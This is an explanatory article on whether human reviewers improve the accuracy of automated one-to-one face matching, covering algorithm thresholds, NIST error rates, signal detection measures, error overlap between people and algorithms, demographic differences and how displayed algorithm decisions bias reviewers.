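# Human review of automated face matching: does it improve on the algorithm alone?

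## One-to-one face matching by people and by algorithms

One-to-one face matching is the task of deciding whether two face images show the same person. It is done when people prove their identity with a photograph, such as at a border, in a bank or in a shop that sells alcohol. People used to do all of this work. Algorithms now do much of it, and in many places a person reviews the algorithm's answer and makes the final decision.

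At a passport check, software compares the photograph stored in an electronic passport's chip with a live picture of the traveller. Grother (2020), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that the two possible errors have different consequences. A false match, in which the software accepts someone carrying another person's passport, harms border security. A false non-match, in which it rejects the passport's real owner, inconveniences the traveller. An officer could look at both photographs and the algorithm's answer, "same person" or "different people", and then accept or overrule that answer. Would this review make the final decisions more accurate than the algorithm's own?

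In the five experiments reported in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), people who worked with a highly accurate algorithm were, on average, less accurate than the algorithm alone. Carragher and Hancock note that even very accurate algorithms make some mistakes that are obvious to a human observer. A reviewer who corrected those and left every other decision alone would improve on the algorithm, but reviewers can also overrule correct decisions. Whether human review helps therefore depends largely on how accurate the reviewer and the algorithm each are, and on which pairs of faces each gets wrong.

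### How an algorithm decides

The software first finds the face in the image. A neural network then turns the face into a vector, a list of typically 128 to 512 numbers that describes the face. The software does the same with the other image and compares the two vectors to produce a similarity score, which is high when the vectors are close. If the score is at or above a fixed threshold, the software decides "same person", and otherwise "different people". When there is a reviewer, they see this decision, called the displayed decision, before giving their answer.

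Each developer reports similarity scores on its own scale, so a score can be interpreted only with the threshold that goes with it. The score is not a probability, and 0.42 does not mean a 42 percent chance that the two people are the same. *NIST Symposium*, a 2024 set of slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson, shows the results of running several commercial algorithms on photographs of John Lennon from different years. One company's algorithm returned a score of 7438.78 and another's returned 0.383, and both were strong matches.

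Somebody also has to choose that threshold, which is as much a policy choice as a technical one. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, ran a research algorithm with a threshold of 0.40 on 78 pairs of faces, half of them match pairs (two images of one person) and half mismatch pairs (images of two people). The match pairs scored between 0.42 and 0.84, and the mismatch pairs between −0.12 and 0.39. Six of the pairs that came close to the threshold illustrate the trade-off: three mismatch pairs that scored 0.28, 0.35 and 0.39, and three match pairs that scored 0.42, 0.47 and 0.47. Here is what happens to those six as the threshold moves.

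| Threshold | False matches (out of 3 mismatch pairs) | False non-matches (out of 3 match pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 3 |

A threshold of 0.40 classifies every pair correctly here, because every match pair in this small set scored higher than every mismatch pair. Over millions of pairs the two ranges of scores overlap, because some photographs of one person look less alike than some photographs of two people. No threshold can then eliminate both kinds of error. An agency that worries about impostors will set a high threshold and accept turning away more genuine travellers. A phone company that wants its customers to unlock their phones on the first try might set a lower one.

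The six pairs also show that an algorithm's errors occur on pairs whose scores fall near the threshold, not at random. People may or may not find the same pairs hard, and that affects whether a reviewer will catch the errors.

### How accurate people are

Matching faces feels easy mostly because the faces people recognise every day belong to people they know. The usual explanation is that they have seen each of those faces in hundreds of conditions (tired, laughing, badly lit, ten years younger) and have learned how it varies, so a new photograph only has to fall within that range. With a stranger, the viewer hasn't learned that range and has to guess whether the differences between two pictures come from the camera, the light and the passing years, or from their showing two different people.

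People are much worse at one-to-one face matching than they tend to expect. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) puts the average person's error rate on standard tests with unfamiliar faces at 10 to 30 percent, depending on the test. Carragher and Hancock report that error rates average roughly 10 to 20 percent with good photographs taken under favourable conditions, but often exceed 30 percent when the photographs vary as much as they do in real identity checks. Guessing would give an error rate of 50 percent. Individual scores range from barely above chance to perfect.

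Three tests supply much of the evidence on how people work with algorithms. The Expertise in Facial Comparison Test has 168 pairs of photographs taken in everyday settings. Photographs of the same person were taken on different days, so clothes and hairstyle don't reveal a match. Its makers chose pairs that both people and the algorithms of the time often got wrong. Experimenters can split the test into two equally difficult halves, each with 42 match and 42 mismatch pairs, and test the same person alone on one half and with help on the other. The Glasgow Face Matching Test 2 revises an older, easier test, with more variation in pose, expression and distance from the camera. It can still be too easy for some purposes. Hua and colleagues first tried its short version, but their participants did unexpectedly well without help, so they changed to harder material, including the short Kent Face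 Matching Test. Each of that test's 40 pairs shows a student's identity card photograph beside a good portrait taken at least three months later.

The algorithm that Hua and colleagues used made no errors on the Kent pairs or on the 40 further pairs of unfamiliar faces that they added. This comparison is cleaner than most because people often get images of this kind wrong. But an algorithm that makes no errors leaves a reviewer nothing to correct, so Hua and colleagues had to change six of its correct decisions to wrong ones, using the six pairs from the threshold example above. The result is a simulated algorithm, meaning a decision aid whose displayed decisions, including its errors, come from the experimenters.

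### How accurate algorithms are now

NIST runs the main public test of face recognition algorithms, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. It was formerly called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (NIST, *Face Technology Evaluations*), and much of the literature still uses that name. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on large collections of photographs that the developers never see. For each collection, NIST fixes the false match rate, at one in a million or one in 100,000, and then counts how many genuine pairs the algorithm rejects.

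The most recent figures come from Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*. The company competes in the evaluation and so has an interest in the subject, but it relays NIST's table as of 19 October 2026, which has one algorithm for each of 451 developers. Neurotechnology calculated the medians itself from that table.

| Images compared | False match rate | False non-match rate, best algorithm | False non-match rate, median algorithm |
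|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots, 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photograph and border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with heads turned 45° or more from each other | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photograph and kiosk photograph | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

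The third row is the closest to a passport check. Out of 100,000 genuine travellers, the best algorithm would wrongly reject 140 and the median algorithm 780. Each would mistake two strangers for the same person about once in a million comparisons. On a test with equal numbers of match and mismatch pairs, like those psychologists give to people, the best algorithm would score about 99.93 percent. Carragher and colleagues likewise put the accuracy of many of the top algorithms above 99.9 percent on high-quality images.

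The last row, for kiosk photographs, shows much higher false non-match rates. A kiosk takes pictures automatically, with nobody there to tell the traveller to look up or step back. Many of the faces point downward, some run off the edge of the frame, and some pictures have other people in the background. The best algorithm's false non-match rate is about 24 times its rate for visa and border photographs, even though NIST allows ten times as many false matches in the kiosk comparison. The median algorithm rejects more than one genuine pair in eight. By the same half-and-half calculation, the best algorithm is correct about 98 percent of the time and the median one about 93 percent.

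Most of the simulated algorithms in the experiments are right on between 90 and 98 percent of pairs. This makes them much less accurate than a leading algorithm with good photographs, and about as accurate as a current algorithm with bad ones. But NIST's settings allow so few false matches that nearly all the kiosk errors are rejections of genuine pairs, whereas experimenters usually give their simulated algorithms equal numbers of false matches and false rejections.

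Poor images hurt some algorithms more than others. *Challenges for FRS* (Busch, 2026) lists pose, illumination, expression, ageing and image quality among the critical factors for face recognition systems. In the NIST figures, the leading algorithms now handle some of these very well. A gap of twelve years between mugshots makes no visible difference to the best error rate, and a large turn of the head raises it only from 0.14 to 0.24 percent. The same turn makes the median algorithm about five times worse. Accuracy therefore varies between algorithms even for one kind of photograph, and reviewers at an agency that bought an average product, or bought a good one years ago, face a different problem from reviewers at an agency with one of the leaders. An algorithm's age alone can matter a great deal. Grother and colleagues report that the false non-match rate of one American developer's algorithms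 fell from 28 percent in 2017 to under 0.2 percent in 2023, with the false match rate at one in a million throughout. The top rankings now change less. When NIST updated its results in March 2026, the leading algorithms were largely the same as in January, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Algorithms far down the list can also do fairly well, and the one in 112th place on border photographs had a false non-match rate of 1.08 percent.

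False matches and false non-matches have different causes. A false non-match happens when something lowers the score for two photographs of the same person, such as underexposure that loses the detail of the face, which happens more often to people with dark skin. A false match happens when two people's faces are similar by the algorithm's measure, and better photography doesn't fix that. Grother and colleagues show two leading algorithms falsely matching close relatives, with scores that pairs of strangers reach less than about once in two million comparisons. They also report that false match rates can differ by a factor of a thousand between demographic groups. Rates are higher for women, the elderly and people from East Asia, South Asia and Africa, although some algorithms developed in China do best on East Asian faces.

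The "one in a million" in the table therefore needs careful interpretation. NIST's test compares strangers who are not trying to pass for one another, although it leaves out pairs of opposite sex, which makes it a little harder than comparing people at random. Real impostors often do try to pass for someone else, and Hua and colleagues describe a common trick, which is to get a genuine document whose owner the impostor happens to resemble. The false match rate among such people must be higher than the one in the table, but we can't tell from the table how much higher.

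### How to score a reviewer, an algorithm and a pair

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct. When a reviewer has seen the algorithm's decision, this share is called aided accuracy. Accuracy combines how well someone tells match pairs from mismatch pairs with how readily they answer "same" when in doubt. Psychologists separate these with two measures from signal detection theory.

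Both start from the hit rate, which is the share of match pairs that get the answer "same", and the false alarm rate, which is the share of mismatch pairs that get the answer "same". A standard function, *z*, converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50 percent becomes 0, a rate of about 84 percent becomes 1, and a rate of about 16 percent becomes −1. Sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two positions:

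*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

For example, one of the algorithms that Carragher and Hancock simulated got two of 84 pairs wrong, one of the 42 match pairs and one of the 42 mismatch pairs. Its hit rate was 41/42, or 0.976, and its false alarm rate was 1/42, or 0.024. The *z* values are 1.981 and −1.981, so *d′* = 1.981 − (−1.981) = 3.962, the figure Carragher and Hancock report. Someone who guesses has equal hit and false alarm rates, and so a *d′* of 0.

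The second measure, the criterion (*c*), is the bias toward one answer. It is the average of the same two *z* values with the sign reversed. A negative criterion means a bias toward "same", and a positive one means a bias toward "different". The algorithm just described has a criterion of 0 because its two error rates are equal.

Suppose an officer called Ana answers "same" to 75 percent of match pairs and 25 percent of mismatch pairs. Her *d′* is 1.35 and her criterion is 0. Her colleague Ben answers "same" to 88 percent of match pairs and 43 percent of mismatch pairs. His *d′* is also 1.35, so he is as good as Ana at telling the two kinds of pair apart, but his criterion is −0.5. At a border, he would let through 43 of every 100 impostors, compared with Ana's 25, but would delay only 12 of every 100 genuine travellers, compared with her 25. Seeing an algorithm's decision could change a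 reviewer's *d′*, criterion, or both, but only a higher *d′* would mean that the reviewer had become better at distinguishing faces.

The third measure, AUC, does not depend on a single threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. Equivalently, AUC is the chance that a randomly picked match pair gets a higher score than a randomly picked mismatch pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The algorithm of Hua and colleagues has an AUC of 1.0 on that set because its lowest-scoring match pair outscored its highest-scoring mismatch pair. People can also have an AUC if they give graded answers, such as "definitely same", "probably same" and "guess same", which serve as similarity scores. AUC does not reflect the threshold actually used, so an algorithm with a perfect AUC can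 still produce many wrong decisions if its owner chooses a poor threshold.

None of these measures determines which score a reviewer and an algorithm together should have to beat. Suppose a reviewer working alone judges 75 percent of face pairs correctly, an algorithm alone 95 percent, and the reviewer with the algorithm's help 85 percent. The help has raised the reviewer's score by ten points, possibly a large improvement by the standards of psychology, but the result is still ten points below the algorithm's score alone. It would be accurate to report either that people "perform better with AI assistance" or that human oversight makes face recognition worse.

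Collaborative gain is a stricter standard than improvement on the reviewer's own unaided score. The team has to be more accurate than both the reviewer alone and the algorithm alone, which in the example means an aided accuracy above 95 percent. According to Carragher and Hancock, this requires the reviewer to follow the algorithm's correct decisions and overrule its incorrect ones. A reviewer who copied every displayed decision would improve from 75 to 95 percent without looking at the faces, but there would be no collaborative gain.

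The right baseline depends on the decision being made. An officer's unaided score is the right baseline for deciding whether to buy software for an officer who will judge the match anyway. If the software is already in place and the question is whether to add an officer to catch its mistakes, the baseline is the algorithm's score alone.

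## When overruling the algorithm raises accuracy

A face pair has only two possible answers, so a reviewer who overrules the algorithm either corrects an error or introduces one. Review raises accuracy only when more than half of the overrulings are correct. This is hard to achieve with an accurate algorithm, because the reviewer has few errors to find and many correct decisions she could mistakenly overrule.

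### The break-even ratio

Let *a* be the algorithm's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects (not the criterion, which is also written *c*), and *o* the share of its correct decisions that she overrules. The team is right when the algorithm is correct and she leaves its decision alone, or when the algorithm is wrong and she corrects it.

team accuracy = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

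Subtracting the algorithm's own accuracy, *a*, leaves (1 − *a*)*c* − *a*·*o*. The team beats the algorithm only if this is above zero, which means

*c*(1 − *a*) > *o*·*a*, or equivalently *c*/*o* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The ratio *c*/*o* is how many times more likely the reviewer is to overrule a wrong decision than a right one. The other side, *a*/(1 − *a*), is the odds that the algorithm is correct.

An algorithm that is right 95 percent of the time makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions. A reviewer who corrects 30 of those errors and changes nothing else raises accuracy to 98 percent. If she also overrules 30 of the 950 correct decisions, or about 3.2 percent of them, accuracy falls back to 95 percent. If she instead overrules 5 percent of them, accuracy falls to about 93 percent, which is worse than the algorithm alone.

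The required ratio rises steeply as algorithms improve. The last column of the table below assumes that the reviewer corrects 60 percent of the errors, like the reviewer described above.

| Algorithm's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 decisions | Break-even ratio *c*/*o* | Share of correct decisions she can overrule before the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 9 | 6.7% |
| 95% | 50 | 19 | 3.2% |
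| 97.6% | 24 | 41 | 1.5% |
| 99% | 10 | 99 | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 999 | 0.06% |

An algorithm that is 99.9 percent accurate makes one error in 1,000 decisions. If a reviewer corrects that error but wrongly overrules one correct decision, accuracy stays the same.

The break-even ratio varies widely in practice. With the NIST error rates in the previous section and a test containing equal numbers of match and mismatch pairs, it would be about 14 for the median algorithm on kiosk photographs and about 1,400 for the best algorithm on visa and border photographs. A reviewer who makes the first system more accurate could easily make the second less accurate while working in the same way.

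### Why a less accurate reviewer can still help

Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, a reviewer working alone gets 200 wrong and the algorithm gets 50 wrong. To improve on the algorithm, she has to overrule it selectively, and how much she can improve on it depends on which pairs she gets wrong.

| Where her 200 errors fall | Pairs on which she and the algorithm disagree | Disagreements in which she is right | Best possible team accuracy |
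|---|---|---|---|
| None on the algorithm's 50 errors | 250 | 50 | 100% |
| At random | 230 | 40 | 99% |
| On all 50 of the algorithm's errors, and 150 others | 150 | 0 | 95% |

If a human reviewer and an algorithm never misjudge the same pair of faces, the reviewer could correct all of the algorithm's errors by overruling it only when it is wrong. Suppose the algorithm misjudges 50 of 1,000 pairs, and the reviewer overrules it only when she feels certain. If she correctly overrules it on 40 of those 50 pairs and mistakenly overrules it on 20 others, their combined accuracy is 97 percent, compared with 95 percent for the algorithm alone, even though she is far less accurate than the algorithm.

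If a reviewer shares all 50 of the algorithm's errors, she cannot raise accuracy by overruling it, however good her judgment is. A face pair can only be judged the same person or different people, so when she and the algorithm are both wrong, they have given the same answer. They therefore disagree only on pairs that the algorithm got right.

Even in the most favourable row, the reviewer is right in only one in five disagreements, so disagreement alone is a poor reason to overrule the algorithm. She needs a way to recognise when she is right, and her confidence might provide one. Carragher and Hancock cite earlier research in which people's confidence in an answer was related to whether it was correct, but they add that people have only moderate insight into their overall ability at the task.

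### How far human and algorithm errors overlap

Real data fall between the extremes in the table. Carragher and Hancock used 383 people's unaided answers to the Expertise in Facial Comparison Test to compare human accuracy on each pair of faces with a neural network's similarity score for that pair. For match pairs the correlation was 0.56, so people tended to do well on the pairs to which the network gave high scores. For mismatch pairs it was −0.27, which also indicates agreement, because a low score is the correct result for two different people. Squaring the correlations shows that the scores account for about 31 percent of the variation in human accuracy on match pairs and 7 percent on mismatch pairs.

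The network got every pair in the test right, so these correlations use its scores rather than its errors. They indicate whether people struggle with the pairs closest to the threshold, where the network would make its first errors. People often do, but there were many exceptions. More than 90 percent of people were right about some pairs that scored close to the threshold, and fewer than half were right about some that scored far from it.

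An earlier comparison of more algorithms had a similar result. In *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020) tested six commercial systems from 2019 on four sets of pairs that are difficult for people. The average correlation between an algorithm's scores and human accuracy was 0.41 for match pairs and 0.27 for mismatch pairs. The average correlation between two algorithms' scores was higher, at 0.72 and 0.57. So the algorithms differed more from people in which pairs were difficult than they did from each other. This is a point in favour of using human reviewers as a second opinion, even though most of the algorithms were much more accurate than the people.

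Hancock and colleagues also found that an algorithm can declare matches that most people would overrule immediately. They altered photographs by computer to change the person's apparent sex or race, and paired each with an unaltered photograph of the same person. The system that did best on the ordinary tests, with six errors in 700 trials, declared a match for 99 to 100 percent of the faces with a changed sex. It did so for 76 percent of the men and 44 percent of the women whose apparent race had changed from White to Black. Whether these decisions were errors is debatable, because both photographs showed the same person. But they show that an algorithm can declare a match despite a difference that a person finds decisive. If two different people ever got a high score despite such a difference, a reviewer would be well placed to notice.

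Actual errors give a more direct test than scores do. Estévez-Almenzara, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, ran two publicly available algorithms on 5,460 pairs. At least one of the algorithms made a false match on 126 pairs and a false non-match on 237. Three people judged each of these pairs, along with 180 that both algorithms had judged correctly, without seeing the algorithms' answers. The researchers averaged the three judgments to get the human answer.

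The groups of three were wrong about only 6 of the 126 false matches and made no errors on the 90 mismatch pairs that both algorithms had judged correctly. They did much worse on match pairs, getting about 30 percent wrong. These errors were concentrated on the pairs that the algorithms had rejected. People found match pairs harder when both algorithms had rejected them than when only one had.

Estévez-Almenzara and colleagues then simulated a review in which the groups' answers replaced the algorithms' on a tenth of the pairs, prioritizing pairs where the algorithms disagreed or were least certain. This would have corrected 98 false matches but only 50 false non-matches, and raised accuracy by about three percentage points, from 93.5 percent.

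In all three comparisons, people and algorithms shared more difficulties on match pairs than on mismatch pairs. A likely reason is that bad light, an odd angle or ten years of ageing hides the resemblance between two photographs of one person from people and algorithms alike. Reviewers therefore have more scope to correct the algorithm's false matches than its missed matches.

How much reviewers can raise accuracy by overruling the algorithm depends on the algorithm. The two algorithms that Estévez-Almenzara and colleagues used each got more than 4 percent of the pairs wrong, and some of the false matches involved people who differed visibly in gender expression or ethnic appearance. A better algorithm with a stricter threshold makes fewer false matches, and those that remain involve people who look more alike.

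Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested this directly with four commercial algorithms in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. They ran nearly nine million comparisons of good-quality photographs across the four algorithms and found the thresholds that gave each one false match rates of one in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million. For each algorithm, they picked the three highest-scoring mismatch pairs between each threshold and the next, and the three lowest-scoring match pairs that still passed the strictest threshold. Then 801 untrained volunteers each judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm, without seeing its decisions.

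The volunteers accepted 8.5 percent of the mismatch pairs from the loosest interval as the same person, and 21 percent of those from the strictest. Their sensitivity (*d′*) fell from 1.81 to 1.24. A tighter threshold therefore makes it harder for a reviewer to improve on the algorithm. The break-even ratio rises because the algorithm makes fewer errors, and *c* falls because the remaining errors are harder to see.

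The choice of algorithm mattered too. In the strictest interval, sensitivity was 1.44 on the pairs from one algorithm and 1.06 on those from another, although the four algorithms had comparable error rates. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that, before buying an algorithm, agencies consider how well people can catch its errors. The suggestion is sensible, but each interval had only three mismatch pairs per algorithm, so a couple of unusually good lookalikes could produce much of the difference.

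The volunteers accepted only 67 percent of the match pairs, with "not sure" counted as a rejection. Suppose an algorithm is 99.9 percent accurate and its errors are all like the strictest false matches here, so that reviewers catch 79 percent of them. Review would then raise accuracy only if reviewers overruled fewer than 0.08 percent of the algorithm's correct decisions. The volunteers rejected 33 percent of the match pairs, a rate that would have to be over 400 times lower to meet that limit. The rate across ordinary travellers would be much lower, because these were the algorithms' lowest-scoring match pairs, and the mix of nine mismatch pairs to three match pairs may also have encouraged people to answer "different".

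Choosing reviewers who are good with faces could increase the overlap between their errors and the algorithm's. Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, compared human and algorithmic judgments of facial similarity. The University of Notre Dame's summary of the research, *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are*, reports that the study had 4,000 participants and that people with more natural skill agreed with the algorithms at least 15 percent more often. Some of that agreement must come from both being right. If some also comes from both being wrong about the same faces, a skilled reviewer would correct fewer errors than expected from her test score. She would also overrule fewer correct decisions, which may matter more when the algorithm is very accurate.

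### Ethnicity as a source of shared error

People are, on average, more accurate with faces of their own race than with those of other races, which psychologists call the other-race effect. Algorithms can also differ in accuracy between groups, as the thousandfold differences in false match rates in the previous section show. If a reviewer and an algorithm are both less accurate on the same group's faces, the algorithm will make more errors on that group and the reviewer will miss a larger share of them.

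Human reviewers and older algorithms have shared similar weaknesses. *Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification* (Jeckeln, Marquis and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of algorithms that developers submitted to NIST in 2006. A combination of algorithms from Western countries did better on Caucasian faces than on East Asian ones, and a combination from East Asian countries did the opposite. People showed a milder version of the same pattern. A Western officer who checked a Western algorithm's decisions on East Asian travellers would therefore have had much the same weakness as the algorithm.

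Jeckeln and colleagues report that nearly all of the 189 algorithms in a later NIST study performed differently by race, but that the groups with the best and worst results varied between algorithms. Their own test used 20 pairs of Black and White faces, chosen because people and a 2019 algorithm found them difficult. A second open-source algorithm had an AUC of 1.00 for White faces and 0.72 for Black faces. Two leading commercial systems from 2022 and 2023 made no errors on either group, while the median AUC for people was between 0.60 and 0.67. At least with good frontal photographs, then, the reviewer may be the main source of unequal accuracy when the best algorithms are used. Twenty pairs are too few to rule out smaller differences between groups in the algorithms' accuracy.

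Reviewers may add considerably to the racial inequality in error rates. In the study by Estévez-Almenzara and colleagues, White participants misjudged 10 percent of the pairs of White faces and 45 percent of the pairs of Black faces. Black participants misjudged 55 percent of the White pairs and 4 percent of the Black pairs. The algorithms' error rates were between 7 and 9 percent for White, Black and Asian faces. The human differences are too large to take as typical, since the participants mostly saw pairs that an algorithm had misjudged. Asian participants also did slightly better on Black faces than on Asian ones, which the other-race effect would not predict.

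People and algorithms may also both be less accurate at matching women's faces. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) reports that people's odds of a correct answer in one-to-one matching were 1.39 times as high for photographs of men as for those of women. Academic algorithms also had a gap, with an odds ratio of 1.28.

All these studies measured people and algorithms separately. In 2022 Carragher and Hancock called for research on how teams perform when they match faces of various ethnicities, which their own experiments didn't address. The overruling formula shows why an average over all travellers would be a poor substitute for such research. Suppose an algorithm is 95 percent accurate for each of two groups, with 1,000 decisions on each, and the reviewer belongs to the first group. For that group she corrects 40 of the 50 errors and overrules 19 correct decisions,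 which raises accuracy to 97.1 percent. For the second group she corrects 25 errors and overrules 38 correct decisions, which lowers accuracy to 93.7 percent. Overall accuracy rises from 95 to 95.4 percent, so the agency would report that human review works even though it made decisions about the second group less accurate.

### When one error costs more than the other

So far every error has counted the same. At a border, accepting an impostor may be much worse than sending a genuine traveller to a second desk, so a reviewer who catches more impostors can be worth having even if she lowers overall accuracy.

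Suppose an algorithm judges 500 match pairs and 500 mismatch pairs, and makes 25 errors on each set. A reviewer checks only the pairs the algorithm accepted. She catches 20 of the 25 false matches but also rejects 60 genuine pairs. In the last rows of the table, each false non-match has a weight of 1, and the weight of a false match varies.

| | Algorithm alone | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
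| False matches | 25 | 5 |
| False non-matches | 25 | 85 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 91% |
| Total cost if a false match costs 1 | 50 | 90 |
| Total cost if a false match costs 10 | 275 | 135 |

The reviewer lowers accuracy by four points and, if a false match is ten times as bad, cuts the total cost by half. She removes 20 false matches and adds 60 false non-matches, so her review pays whenever a false match costs more than three times as much as a false non-match. (Her salary and the travellers' waiting time would raise that figure.)

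However, raising the algorithm's threshold is a cheaper way to make the same trade. A cautious reviewer should therefore be compared with an algorithm whose owner has already set the threshold according to how much each kind of error matters. If a stricter threshold could remove 20 false matches while wrongly rejecting fewer than 60 travellers, it would do better than the reviewer in the example.

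With good photographs, a stricter threshold could probably reduce false matches as much as the reviewer in the example did, while rejecting fewer genuine pairs. The four commercial algorithms that Edakoth and colleagues used rejected at most 1 percent of genuine pairs at every threshold, from a false match rate of one in 1,000 to one in a million. Tightening the threshold across that range reduces false matches a thousandfold and adds few rejections of genuine pairs. The reviewer reduced false matches fivefold but rejected 60 of the 475 genuine pairs she saw, or nearly 13 percent.

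Some pairs of different people look so alike that they score higher than many genuine pairs. Raising the threshold enough to reject such a false match would also reject all the genuine pairs with lower scores. A reviewer may notice a scar, a mole or a tattoo that the algorithm ignores, and she can reject that one pair without affecting any other.

If the agency were instead checking the identity of people collecting a pension, it might consider a wrongful refusal ten times as bad as a wrongful payment. The algorithm's 50 errors would again have a weighted total of 275, but the reviewer's extra refusals would bring the total with review to 855.

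## How a displayed decision shifts the reviewer's judgment

The break-even formula treats the share of errors a reviewer corrects and the share of correct decisions she overrules as fixed. But the volunteers who judged face pairs for Edakoth and colleagues never saw the algorithm's decision, whereas a reviewer at a border does. If seeing "same" or "different" on her screen moves her judgment toward the algorithm's, she will correct fewer of its errors and overrule fewer of its correct decisions. Being easily influenced could therefore make her more or less useful, depending on how often the algorithm is right.

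To isolate the influence of a displayed decision, researchers used simulated algorithms. They showed each pair of faces to some people with the label "same" and to others with the label "different", so any average difference in their answers must come from the label.

### Labels that people tried to ignore

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed students 210 pairs of faces, each a student identity card photograph beside a well-lit portrait. Only 15 of the pairs were mismatches. An on-screen label read "same" in green, "different" in red or "unresolved" in yellow, much like the display that operators of automated passport gates watch. The labels were correct on 60 percent of the pairs, wrong on 20 percent and unresolved on 20 percent. The unresolved pairs represented travellers whom a gate cannot process and an officer must judge unaided.

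Fysh and Bindemann ran three experiments with thirty students in each. In one, they told the students that some labels were wrong and to ignore all the labels. In another, they told a new group that most labels were correct but that it was important to check each pair carefully. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Instruction and type of pair | Correct label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label |
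|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels, match pairs | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels, mismatch pairs | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check each pair, match pairs | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check each pair, mismatch pairs | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The students who tried to ignore the labels were still 8 or 9 percentage points less accurate when the label was wrong than when it was correct. For the students who checked each pair, the gap was about 20 points. They accepted 52 percent of the impostors labelled "same", compared with 31 percent of those labelled unresolved. The 52 percent comes from only 90 answers, because each student saw just three impostors labelled "same".

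The students who checked each pair also overruled 15 percent of the correct "same" labels and 30 percent of the correct "different" labels. Fysh and Bindemann suspected that people had learned to distrust the labels after seeing wrong ones on easy pairs early in the task.

In another experiment, the researchers held back every wrong label until the last 70 pairs, and during the first 70 they told the students after each answer whether it was right. The wrong labels then lowered accuracy by 25 points on match pairs and 39 points on mismatch pairs. Accuracy with wrong labels was significantly lower than among the students who had tried to ignore the labels, but not significantly lower than among those who had checked each pair. The 39-point figure is uncertain because each student saw only one wrongly labelled mismatch pair in the last 70. Still, the pattern is worrying for border control,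 where an operator using a good algorithm would see a very long run of correct decisions before each error.

### Less attention or a different criterion

Fysh and Bindemann suggested that the labels might change people's judgments by drawing attention away from the photographs. Faces usually hold people's attention, but people can direct it elsewhere when something else on the screen is useful. Students who had learned to trust the labels may have looked at those and taken less information from the faces.

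The other explanation is that people examine the faces as closely as ever but shift their criterion, which is how much resemblance they require before answering "same". A moderate likeness is enough when the screen shows "same" but not when it shows "different".

The two explanations predict different effects on sensitivity. A criterion shift leaves *d′* unchanged, but a reviewer who pays less attention to the faces has less information about them, so her *d′* should be lower than without a label.

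Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this by giving 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces. They excluded 33 people from the analysis for misjudging two easy pairs of celebrities. The volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale from −3 (certain the faces belonged to different people) to +3 (certain they belonged to the same person). One group of 120 saw no labels. Everyone else saw "same person" on half the pairs and "different people" on the other half, and the labels were correct half the time. In the table, any rating of 1 or more counts as accepting the pair as a match.

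| Label | Match pairs accepted | Mismatch pairs accepted | Accuracy | *d′* | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 75% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 73% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 75% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

Changing the label from "different people" to "same person" made volunteers more likely to judge that two faces belonged to the same person, by 6 percentage points for match pairs and 8 points for mismatch pairs. The criterion moved by 0.22, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for the two labels did not overlap. The intervals for *d′* overlapped, and AUC differed by less than 0.02 between conditions. Volunteers of different ages, sexes and races showed similar shifts.

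The effect was reliable but not large. The average rating moved by 0.39 of a step on the seven-point scale, and the change was significant for six of the 12 pairs. Howard and colleagues also describe the shift as a full step, but this refers to answers near the middle of the scale, where the label made as much difference as moving the cut-off for "same" by one step. The label could change an answer there from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces matched.

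The labels had about the same effect whether the booklet credited them to a computer or to a person. Before starting, 18 percent of the volunteers asked about people said they did not trust others' ability to identify someone, while 8 percent of those asked about computers said they did not trust a computer's. Yet the labels changed the acceptance of match pairs by 5.8 percentage points when credited to a computer and by 5.2 points when credited to a person. For mismatch pairs, the changes were 8.7 and 8.3 points. A second officer's opinion might therefore influence a reviewer about as much as an algorithm's decision does.

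The results of Fysh and Bindemann also look like a criterion shift when sorted by which label was shown rather than by whether it was correct. Among the students who checked each pair, the average rates give a *d′* of 1.56 for correctly labelled pairs and only 0.36 for wrongly labelled ones. A criterion shift would produce this apparent drop in sensitivity without any loss of attention, because leaning toward the label helps on every correctly labelled pair and hurts on every wrongly labelled one.

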